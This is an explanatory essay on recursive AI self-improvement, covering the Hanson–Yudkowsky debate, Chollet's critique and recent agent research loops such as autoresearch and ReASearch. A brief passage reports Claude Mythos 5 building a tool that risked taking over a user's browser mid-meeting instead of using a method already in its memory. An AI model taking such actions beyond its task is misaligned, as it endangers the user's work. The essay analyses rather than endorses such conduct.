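# Which general capabilities would help an AI system improve itself: long-term memory, sample efficiency, world modelling and planning

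## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better AI system, which then helps to make a better one still. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came into use in the 2000s through the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "seed AI" was a system designed to understand and modify itself. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the vocabulary from Good onwards and finds that most of the terms never caught on outside the publications where they first appeared. AI systems now write code, run experiments and train small models, so researchers can observe parts of the process directly.

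Four general abilities would help with almost any search for a better design, whether of a bridge, a drug or a computer program: remembering past attempts, learning a lot from each trial, predicting what a change will do, and planning several steps ahead. The same abilities would help an AI system search for better AI designs. Each gain might then make the next one easier, though several things could prevent that.

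### The improvement loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has for some time given its new models the same small exercise, which it describes in *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026). The model receives code that trains a small language model, and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again.

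An AI system that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the better ones is a search agent. It optimises, which means it searches a space of possible designs or actions for ones that score higher on some measure. Here the designs are versions of the script and the measure is speed. Each turn of the improvement loop has five steps: propose, predict, test, judge and keep.

The agent first proposes a change, such as rewriting a routine on the graphics chip to fetch less data from memory, or removing a duplicate calculation from the script.

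Next, the system can predict what the change will do before starting a full run. Many agents skip this step or do it only implicitly, but *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a clear example. Its agents were trying to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs. Before launching a run, some of them simulated a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model after each training step) on made-up data to check whether it behaved sensibly.

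The next step is the test. In *AutoScientists* (2026), each test is a five-minute training run on a single graphics chip, and the result is one number, the model's error on text it did not train on.

Judging a result can be hard even when the score is a time in seconds. Anthropic's own exercise had a fault for about a year because the test machines could have any of several processor types, so the measured speed depended partly on which machine a run got. In June 2026 Anthropic limited the test to one processor type and repeated it, with roughly 30 trials per model. The average speedup of Claude Mythos Preview went from 42 times to 61 times, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Training results also vary by chance, so the agents in *Prime Agent* had to confirm each record by averaging eight runs with different random starting points.

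The evaluator is whatever decides whether a change is an improvement (a test, a metric, a model or a person). It also has to rule out ways of scoring well without a real improvement. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes instructions for a task that does this. The agent starts with a script that reaches a target error in 3,325 training steps and must reduce the number of steps needed. It may edit only one file and may not change the data, the batch size or the model's architecture. Changing the planned number of steps does not count as an improvement. If the model never reaches the target, the agent gets a penalty score above 7,000.

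Last, the agent keeps the change or discards it, and the next round starts from the better version. The agent must also decide whether to run another round, and a poor decision can limit how much it improves. On Anthropic's corrected test, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a 33-fold speedup, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 51-fold. The transcripts suggest that Opus 4.8 averaged less because it typically judged its result sufficient and stopped after one round of follow-up work. Its best attempts came close to the best of Opus 4.7.

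Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made the script about 4 times faster, which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of skilled human work. Claude Mythos 5, about a year later, made it about 70 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading such a multiple as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Gains are smaller when the code is already efficient, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set error level on eight graphics chips. Entrants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds. *Aster* (2026) reports that its search agent, also called Aster, then cut another 1.6 seconds in eight rounds.

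### What an AI system can change

Nothing in the exercise so far has improved the agent. The script is faster, but the model that rewrote it is unchanged and will have the same abilities when it works on the next script. So whether a change counts as self-improvement depends on what was changed.

The easiest thing for an AI system to change is its answer, in this case the script. It can revise a draft as often as time allows, but the improvement doesn't carry over to later tasks.

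It is a little harder for a system to change its harness, which is the code, tools, prompts and stored notes that turn a model into an agent. The same model can behave quite differently in different harnesses. In *Prime Agent*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 wrote a small testing tool and used it to run about ninety screening experiments and obtain all 19 of its confirmed records. In its own standard harness, the same model edited files directly and built no such tool. Since a harness consists of text and code, an agent can change it in minutes and use the result at once.

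Changing the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets, takes more, because it requires training data, computing power and a way to check that the new version has not lost an old skill. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe a system called SEAL in which a model writes its own training material and trains on it. The model is then rewarded according to how well the updated version performs, so that it learns to write more effective material. In a case close to the running example, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) applied reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to an agent working on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent proposed edits and a separate model implemented them. Rewarding the agent for progress per unit of time led to lower error within the same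 time budget than rewarding it for reaching the target sooner. This training improves the agent's tendency to propose useful edits, so the improvement can remain after work on the script ends.

The hardest thing to change is the research process that produces the system's successor. Favaro and Clark divide this process into engineering (writing the code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Research requires judgement, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. Testing a change to the research process can require training a large model, so feedback is slow and expensive.

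The speed exercise is relevant to this level in one way, because a trick that speeds up a small training run sometimes works on a large one. The optimiser Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, later used it in training. Such gains add up, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 every year.

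### Where the four capabilities act

Long-term memory is information that a system keeps and reuses across tasks and sessions, either in stored notes or in its weights. In the self-improvement loop, the agent records what it tried when it keeps or discards a change, and consults that record when it proposes the next one. Claude models do this with memory files, which are notes they read at the start of a session or write during it. The agent must also use what it has stored. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos 5 built a new screenshot tool that risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting, even though its memory already contained a method that worked. Storing the lesson in the weights instead would require continual learning, in which a system learns during use and retains what it learns without losing what it knew before.

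Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example or trial. It matters when the system uses one result to choose the next change. After a failed run, one agent may learn only that the edit did not help, while another may work out that the script was waiting for data and rule out a whole family of edits. At five minutes a trial on one chip, a search takes more than eight hours if it needs 100 trials and less than two if it needs 20.

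A world model predicts what will follow from an action, and an agent uses it at the predict step. It can be separate, like the simulated optimiser in *Prime Agent*, or internal, as when a model predicts, without writing it down, that an edit will save memory. Both kinds let the agent drop some bad ideas without running them, though an inaccurate world model will also lead it to drop some good ones.

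Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by comparing where different sequences would lead. It shapes an agent's proposals over many rounds. Suppose a new data layout slows the script down at first and speeds it up only when a second change makes use of it. An agent that looks only one step ahead will discard the layout. Planning also includes deciding how to divide the available trials. *AutoScientists* split its agents into separate teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser, and the three teams ran their experiments in parallel.

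The four capabilities are hard to tell apart from a system's behaviour. Anthropic did not run the speed exercise on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, because recent models had exceeded the highest human scores on many of its automated research tasks. It instead examined everyday use within the company and found, among other faults, that the model repeatedly tried actions that were not working. The model may have failed to consult a record of earlier attempts, learn from their results, predict the next result or consider another approach. Identifying the cause requires experiments that vary one capability and hold the others constant.

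An agent with better long-term memory, sample efficiency, world modelling or planning may need fewer training runs to test its changes, but each run still takes as long as the script and the hardware require.

### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Writers on the subject agree that AI self-improvement means AI capabilities feeding back into AI development, but they disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe three uses of the term in a note on the debate.

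On the loosest definition, any feedback from AI to AI development counts as self-improvement. The note lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who use the term this way. Using a chatbot to fix a bug in training code would already qualify. Cunningham and colleagues object that this is nothing special, since almost every technology in human history has contributed to its own improvement.

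Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises every year.

Favaro and Clark's definition requires an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Cunningham notes that Clark also uses a looser definition in his newsletter, where he distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity.

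How autonomously an AI system does research and how much it speeds up progress can vary independently. A system might do all the research without help and still progress ever more slowly, if each improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress could also speed up for years while people still choose the problems. For this reason Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a stricter meaning than Good's.

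From here on, recursive self-improvement means improvement in which the improved system carries out the next round. This asks for more than the loosest use, and it leaves strength and autonomy open as things to measure. Zhou and colleagues define the term in nearly the same way and write one round as

$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t,\ F(P(A_t)))$$

where $A_t$ is the whole system, model and harness together, at round $t$. The function $P$ uses the current system to produce a candidate for its replacement, $F$ attaches feedback to that candidate, and $R$ decides what to retain. The retained system, $A_{t+1}$, then does the proposing in the next round. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, draw the line in the same place: repeated optimisation alone is not enough, because a gain has to strengthen the capacity to produce later gains.

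By this standard, an agent that works on the training script for a hundred rounds and carries nothing over to its next task has not improved itself, even if the script ends up 70 times faster. If it also leaves notes that make its proposals better on the next script, it has improved itself in a small way. If its tricks are used to train the next Claude, and that model takes over the search, that also counts as self-improvement, though each cycle takes months and people do much of the work in between.

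## Why would a general ability to optimise produce compounding gains?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones and start an "intelligence explosion". An earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), describes the same idea as a threshold, with the explosion starting once a machine is good enough for people to set it to work on a better one.

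The argument works well for the first round of improvement. People built the first such machine, so it is about the best they can design. Because it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself.

Compounding gains in later rounds depend on two assumptions that Good's premises do not include. The first is that the new machine is better at designing machines, and not just at chess or medical diagnosis. The second is that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first round adds 10 percentage points, the next 5, the one after that 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than its predecessor but the total gain never passes 20 points. Good's premises are compatible with that outcome as well as with an intelligence explosion.

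Good's argument also assumes a machine that outdoes people at everything, so it is of little help in understanding a system that does only part of the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essays are more useful here because they break self-improvement down into parts.

### The optimiser and what it optimises

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky defines optimisation as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. A working car is such a target, because randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that could travel. A process is a more powerful optimiser if it can reach more improbable designs. This definition covers both engineers and natural selection, which has no goals but accumulates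 whatever reproduces well.

In Yudkowsky's account, an optimiser's speed depends on slope, resources and efficiency. Slope is the number and quality of the opportunities near the current design. Resources are the computing power, data and trials available for exploring them. Efficiency is how well the optimiser uses those resources, which depends on its design and knowledge. When an agent speeds up a training script, the slope is steep while the script is full of waste and flattens as the agent removes it. The resources are chips and time. A model that finds a speedup in ten runs is more efficient than one that needs fifty.

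The most important step in understanding self-improvement is to distinguish the optimiser from its products. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection itself, but cats don't improve natural selection. Yudkowsky finds only a handful of exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, that changed how selection operates, and biologists treat them as the great turning points in the history of life. Human progress looks similar. The brain's products, such as writing and science, have kept improving and have made people much better at discovery, but the brain itself, which is the optimiser here, has hardly changed in ten thousand years.

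An AI system could break this pattern. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. That is an ordinary programming task. But if the system uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself, and it will then start the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky calls this recursion and compares it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest every year receives a total that grows in a straight line,

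$$y = m \cdot t$$

where $t$ is time and $m$ is the yearly payment. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest gets growth that depends on the amount already there,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m \cdot y$$

where $m$ is now the interest rate, and the solution is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky did not think that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving equations like these. The comparison is there to explain why past trends might be a poor guide: the past did not contain this feedback loop.

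A feedback loop can also produce almost no gain. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped finding more. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall like this or to improve very rapidly, since steady progress at a human pace would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

### Can the gain be reinvested?

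Hanson challenged all this with a historical case. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, and then led a team that built tools to build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson asked why a small AI project should do any better.

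Yudkowsky argues that any rise in productivity matters for self-improvement only to the extent that it leads to tools that bring further rises. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting on a screen to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their work was struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%. Most of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a word processor can't change the brain that does this thinking. The same limit applies to inventing a better computer.

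Gains can also shrink because a group depends on the rest of the world for technical progress. If a team produces only 1% of the technical progress it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%.

How much a leak of this kind costs is easiest to see with an optimising compiler, which is a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Someone can run it on its own code, and it will become faster, but usually only once. Yudkowsky works through a more favourable case in which the compiler normally runs out of time before it has tried every optimisation, so that a faster version also finds more of them. The first pass makes it 20% faster. The next brings the total to 24%, the one after that to 24.8%, and the total levels off at 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before. If the first gain is $g$ and each later gain is $k$ times its predecessor,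 the total is

$$g + gk + gk^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is below 1, and here that gives 20% divided by 0.8. If $k$ is 1 or more there is no ceiling. Yudkowsky took $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and where a pile of uranium sustains a reaction only if $k$ is at least 1.

Engelbart's mouse had a low $k$. Yudkowsky remarks that the outcome might have been different if each click had raised the user's IQ by one point, because the mouse would then have improved the part of the work that produces inventions.

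The test sorts the cases from the speed exercise fairly well. A faster training script doesn't help the agent that wrote it, unless the same trick is used to train a later model. The small testing tool that Kimi K3 built in *Prime Agent* helped because every later screening experiment ran through it, though it did little to improve the quality of the ideas.

Neither side of the debate had measured $k$. Hanson doubted that modern computer tools make an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, especially at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain would not settle the matter, because most of it might not be reinvestable. For AI systems, the answer still depends on $k$, which probably differs considerably between tasks such as writing code and choosing experiments.

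### The rate of improvement as a product

It helps to put the argument in numbers. For a search agent that works on an AI system, a simple model is

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \text{trials per month} \times \text{chance a trial succeeds} \times \text{gain per success} \times \text{share of gains retained}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that an agent runs 100 trials a month, 2% of them succeed, each success improves the system by 1%, and half of the gain lasts. The system then improves by 100 × 2% × 1% × 50%, or 1% a month. The other half of the gain disappears because some successes were luck, some changes cancel each other out, and some lessons are lost when a session ends.

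Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the rate, and a factor close to zero makes the others nearly useless. For example, an agent that has brilliant ideas but retains none of them makes no progress.

Long-term memory mainly raises the share of gains retained. If three quarters of each gain lasted instead of half, the rate would rise from 1% to 1.5% a month. Memory also raises the chance that a trial succeeds, since an agent with a record of its failures can avoid repeating them.

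Sample efficiency also affects the chance that a trial succeeds. An agent that learns more from each result has better information when it picks the next trial, so its success rate should rise faster during a search.

A world model helps before the trial, by predicting which ideas are worth testing. Suppose the agent has 200 ideas a month, of which 4 would work, and time to test 100. If it picks at random, it will test 2 good ideas on average. If its predictions let it discard 100 ideas and lose only one good one, it will test 3, raising the chance of success per trial from 2% to 3%. If a simulation is accurate enough to replace the real test, the agent can also run more trials per month.

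Planning can raise the gain per success, because it lets the agent make changes that help only in combination. It can also raise the number of trials per month by dividing the work so several experiments run at once.

The model is crude because it treats the factors as independent when they aren't. For example, an agent that runs ten times as many trials will soon use up its best ideas, and its trials will then succeed less often. The model is mainly useful for separating two effects that people often confuse.

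Suppose first that a better world model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and that nothing else changes. The rate goes from 1% to 2% a month. This is a large gain, but it happens once, and a year later the rate is still 2%. The system under improvement does grow exponentially, since each month's percentage builds on the last. That alone is no explosion. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which also grows exponentially and never makes its owner suddenly rich. (Yudkowsky's bond gives a straight line in the equivalent case because he counts in dollars and the owner spends the interest. In either unit, what matters is whether the gains raise the rate of later gains.)

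Now suppose the agent is improving itself, and each 1% improvement makes its trials 1% more likely to succeed. It starts by improving 1% a month. After one month, each trial has a 2.02% chance of success instead of 2%, so the agent improves at 1.01% a month, and this rate keeps rising. The table compares this agent with two whose capabilities stay fixed. Each figure is the level reached as a multiple of the starting level.

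| Invented case | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker capability, fixed: always 1% a month | 1.13 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Better capability, fixed: always 2% a month | 1.27 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Weaker capability that improves itself: 1% a month at first | 1.13 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

After a year, the self-improving agent is almost level with the weaker fixed one (13.5% against 12.7%), and it overtakes the better fixed one only in month 82. The speed of progress over a year or two is therefore weak evidence of whether gains are compounding. One would have to measure whether the rate of progress is rising, and then check that the rise does not come from more chips or staff. Beyond seven years the numbers for the self-improving agent become absurd, because the example leaves out diminishing returns.

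The result also depends heavily on how much each gain helps the agent make further gains. If a 1% improvement in the agent raised its chance of success by only 0.1%, the rate after five years would be about 1.06% a month, a change hardly anybody would notice. This is Engelbart's problem again, because the agent gets better mostly at things that don't help it improve itself.

### Does progress come from general ability or from specific knowledge?

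The product has a single factor for the chance of success. This implies that skill at finding improvements is one thing that an agent can carry from task to task. Hanson doubts that much of this general skill exists. Writing about Engelbart, he said that most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He gives the example of New York, which is enormously valuable even though nobody deeply understands how it is organised or why it works. Nobody expects a genius to devise a theory of cities and use it to build a vastly better one, because a city works well when people have got a great many details right. Hanson thinks that minds also depend on getting many details right.

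Hanson still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he describes the key to intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general. He reasons that most of the value in other kinds of tools also lies in the specific ones. A later post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, again concludes that self-improvement is unlikely to cause a sudden takeoff in one small system, because innovation is rarely that lumpy.

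After a live debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson said their main disagreement was over how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky's evidence that they are large came mostly from biology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so human ability has a strong common factor. Humans also dominate chimpanzees, although the two brains have much the same parts and the human one is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of that body size. Hanson suggested that the common factor might instead come from assortative mating (people with different talents having children together), from tasks that draw on several abilities at once, or from some general resource in brain chemistry. He thought the human advantage over chimpanzees might come from culture, which gives little benefit until a species has enough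 of it and a great deal afterwards.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also both cited Eurisko in support of their views. Douglas Lenat, who wrote the program, concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and turned to Cyc, a huge collection of hand-coded common knowledge. Hanson found this reasonable. Yudkowsky called Cyc's contents almost entirely fake knowledge, because the program could store the sentences but not understand them.

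Large language models have since supported part of each view. A single general training method, applied to text, produced systems that write code, translate and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each skill needs its own carefully built mechanism. But the method works only with a very large amount of content, as Lenat would have expected, and engineers have improved it through many small changes.

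Much of the quarrel was over whether one project could outrun the rest of the world within weeks. Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast worldwide. Compounding requires neither a single project pulling ahead nor a grand insight. It can come from thousands of small insights, which an agent that can run hundreds of trials is well suited to finding. For example, the NanoGPT speedrun record fell through many separate changes, and search agents have begun to add some of their own.

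Hanson's objection lowers two of the four factors. If progress consists of small, specific findings, the gain per success is small, and so is the share that carries over to other work, because a trick for one routine on one chip seldom helps elsewhere. I take this as a reason to expect slower compounding that depends more on memory of past findings than on raw cleverness.

### Is intelligence tied to its environment?

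François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, disputed the premise on different grounds in the 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet argued that intelligence exists only in relation to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. People with extraordinarily high IQs rarely have extraordinary achievements. Humans of ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but accomplished far less, because most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. If these surroundings set the limit, improving the brain alone changes little.

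The octopus example is less of a problem for the argument than it seems. Humans evolved as foragers who made stone tools, yet they can learn algebra and fly aircraft, so ability can extend far beyond the environment that shaped it. More importantly, compounding only requires an agent that is good at improving AI systems, not one that is good at everything. The environment for that work consists of code, papers and training runs, where search agents already operate.

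The point about civilisation is harder to answer. An agent can read what people have written and use the same software, so it starts with much of what Chollet calls external intelligence. But it still has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish. In terms of the product, a better model may raise the chance of success while these delays limit the number of trials per month. The point about civilisation also implies that much of the improvement may take place outside the model, in shared tools and records, which is one reason to count the harness as part of the system that improves.

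### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet also appealed to a 1997 proof by David Wolpert and William Macready that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, provided that neither method tests the same design twice. "All possible problems" means every way of assigning scores to designs, with each equally likely. This appears to rule out a general ability to optimise.

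A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent has to choose a learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step. The rate can be low, medium or high, and each setting either passes or fails, so there are eight possible problems. The agent may test two settings. A cautious agent tests low and then medium, while a jumping agent tests low and then high. Each finds a setting that passes unless both of its tests fail, which happens in two of the eight problems, so both agents succeed in six. Using the first result to choose the second test doesn't help either, because that result gives no information about the other settings. If low fails, four problems remain possible, and medium and high each pass in two of them.

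In real settings, however, neighbouring learning rates usually give similar results. Removing the two problems in which medium differs from both of its neighbours (pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-fail) reflects this and leaves six. The cautious agent succeeds in four of them and the jumping agent in five. When low has failed, medium passes in one of the three remaining problems and high passes in two, so an agent that knows neighbouring rates tend to give similar results will do better to try high next. The cautious agent does better only in the fail-pass-fail problem, which has been removed and whose real-world equivalents are rare.

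In a 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky argued that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no regularities, whereas the actual world has many. For example, similar designs tend to behave alike, outcomes tend to have few causes, and a change that helps a small model often helps a larger one. A method that exploits such regularities can beat another on nearly every problem people care about.

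The theorem limits how general an optimiser can be, because an optimiser's advantage extends only to problems that share the structure it exploits. Only evidence can settle whether the search for better AI shares enough structure with the tasks that today's models learn from.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

Some of that evidence comes from test scores. Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, whereas the correlation would be weak if every ability depended on its own specific knowledge. David Ilić, in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores, to 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance.

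Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a similar pattern across about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Three dimensions accounted for roughly 97% of the variation across standard benchmarks. The largest was general, and the other two leaned towards reasoning and programming. Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), and preferred three correlated factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) to a single one. The studies disagree about whether there is one factor or a few, but none found dozens of unrelated skills.

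A common factor can arise without any common mechanism. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that if each test draws on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, the samples will overlap and the scores will correlate. Hanson's suggestion about tasks that draw on several abilities is similar. For AI models, an even simpler explanation is that developers who spend more on computing power and data usually get a model that is better at everything, so the factor may partly measure budget. Ilić found a moderate correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size. Many entries on public leaderboards are also variants of a few base models, which probably makes the scores correlate more strongly.

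Whether gains compound depends partly on what explains the factor. If it reflects better methods of learning and reasoning, an agent that improves those methods improves much of what it does, including its own research. If it mostly reflects the training budget, a general gain requires more chips, which the agent can't produce by rewriting code. The correlations aren't enough to establish which explanation is right, because they come from comparing finished models and don't show what happens to the other abilities when someone improves just one.

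Most of these benchmarks also consist of questions that a model answers in one sitting, whereas a search for better designs takes many rounds and its result depends on when the agent stops. In Anthropic's speed exercise, Claude Opus 4.8 fell short in choosing when to stop.

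## What does long-term memory add?

How much long-term memory helps a search agent depends on where the agent stores what it has learned and whether it uses the right lesson at the right moment.

### Notes and weights

Most agents store lessons as text notes outside the model. To benefit from a note, an agent has to write it, find it when a similar situation comes up, and act on it. Simple agents read a whole file of notes at the start of each session. Others search a larger store and copy the closest matches into the context, which is the text the model can read at one time.

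Any of these steps can go wrong. A summary might record that a larger batch size failed but leave out that nobody had adjusted the learning rate. A search might return nothing, or a note about a task that is only superficially similar. Even a note in the model's context may have no effect, as happened with Claude Mythos 5 and its screenshot tool.

The other place to store a lesson is the weights. Further training on new experience changes how the model responds, so it doesn't need to look the lesson up. But many skills share the same weights, so training on a new task can damage an old skill. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and does an old task correctly whenever $a + b = 2$. A new task requires $a = 3$. Training on the new task alone moves $a$ to 3 and leaves $b$ at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the model fails the old task. Researchers call this catastrophic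 forgetting. The values $a = 3$ and $b = -1$ would satisfy both tasks, and training on old and new examples together would find them, but the developer must keep the old examples and pay to train on them again.

Notes are also easier to manage. A person can read, correct or delete a note, or give it to a different model, but nobody has a simple way to remove a single lesson from a model's weights. The experiments below all use notes and leave the weights unchanged.

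### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets a coding agent experiment overnight with training a language model (Karpathy, 2026). It has three main files. The first contains the data preparation and evaluation, which the agent may not change. The second contains the training code, and is the only file the agent edits. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

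The agent changes the training code, trains a model for five minutes and measures the model's error on text it was not trained on. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Because every run lasts five minutes, a larger model completes fewer training steps, so it reaches a lower error only if it learns enough from each step.

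Karpathy ran a private version of this loop on nanochat, training code that was already well tuned. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, just under 3%. The agent caught some things Karpathy had missed, such as a normalisation step that lacked a scaling factor (Schmid, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*).

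Karpathy's own pages confirm the gain in speed, measured as the time eight graphics chips need to train a model to the level of GPT-2. In nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy reports a new record of 1.80 hours on 9 March, 11% less than the 2.02 hours listed from just before the experiment, and attributes all the improvements to autoresearch. The agent had worked on a model with 12 layers, and its changes carried over to one with 24. The leaderboard does not give the number of experiments, so the figures of 700 and 20 come from Fortune and Schmid. They are plausible, since 700 runs in two days is about 15 an hour, a little more than the public version completes.

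Autoresearch's log probably records failed changes as well as successful ones. Bob (2026), in *Karpathy's autoresearch has no memory. Here's what we added*, claims that the log records only the changes it kept, but also says that each line includes a status, which would be pointless if every line recorded a success. Bob may have confused the log with the code's version history. The agent saves each edit and then resets the code if the edit fails, so the current version descends only from successful edits.

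Even a complete log of this kind has only one short line per attempt and no analysis of why it failed. Bob built a similar loop for an agent called gptme and found that, once the easy gains were gone, the loop kept trying similar changes that did not work. In one case it kept editing a data pipeline when the fault was in the software that read the model's answers. In Bob's remedy, five rejections in a row trigger a model to read the raw logs of the failed tests, diagnose the cause and pass the diagnosis to the next attempt.

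Karpathy later ran another round, which cut the record from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, he says the new instructions told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. It came back with new settings and also with changes to the architecture, some of which helped. The agent was drawing on many other people's recorded findings, which a person had told it to consult.

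### Experiments with and without memory

Neither round included a comparison with an agent that had no memory. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes one for ReASearch, an agent that improves prompts, programs and training code. ReASearch keeps a file of lessons on what worked, what didn't and what to try next, and a tree of the versions it has tried. The researchers removed both and left everything else unchanged.

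In one test the agent wrote a prompt to help a smaller model with AIME, a mathematics competition. The smaller model solved 46.0% of the problems with its original prompt, 52.0% with the prompt from the full agent and 49.3% with the prompt from the agent without memory. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the corresponding scores were 35.6%, 53.3% and 48.1%. Without memory, the improvement was therefore 44% smaller on AIME and 29% smaller on Terminal-Bench. The AIME result is weak evidence, because the test has only 30 problems and the difference between the two agents' prompts is less than one problem.

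Removing memory also lowered the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 50.0% to 39.2%. Removing the agent's ability to run Python code for its own analysis hurt more, lowering the score to 32.5%.

The most suggestive result comes from the Heilbronn triangle problem, in which the agent must place points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Without memory, the agent's best result was 9% worse with 11 points, and the loss grew with each added point, reaching 20% with 15. Memory may therefore become more valuable as a search gets harder, though this is based on only five cases. Li and colleagues write that the Python tool mattered slightly more than memory on this problem, but in their figures memory mattered more in three of the five cases.

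The ablation did not cover the training of language models, which is closest to self-improvement. Li and colleagues tested whether one such run could help another by giving a new NanoGPT run the lessons from an earlier run that had reached an error of 0.969. The new run started at 0.977 instead of the usual 0.998, so it began with almost three quarters of the earlier run's gain. Both runs worked on the same task, however, so the agent could largely repeat steps that had already worked.

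Li and colleagues also compared ReASearch with Karpathy's public setup, using the same model, equivalent instructions and the same total time. The two performed about equally on NanoGPT, with errors of 0.976 and 0.974. ReASearch did better on the other four tasks, including image classification, where it reached 84.0% accuracy against 78.6%. The researchers attribute this to how ReASearch presents its memory. At every turn, the agent sees its last 20 experiments, its lessons and, when progress has stalled, a warning. In Karpathy's setup, the agent has to decide to look these things up, and a stuck agent often doesn't. This explanation is plausible, but the two systems also had different tools, and the better display of memory made no measurable difference on NanoGPT, the task Karpathy's setup was built for.

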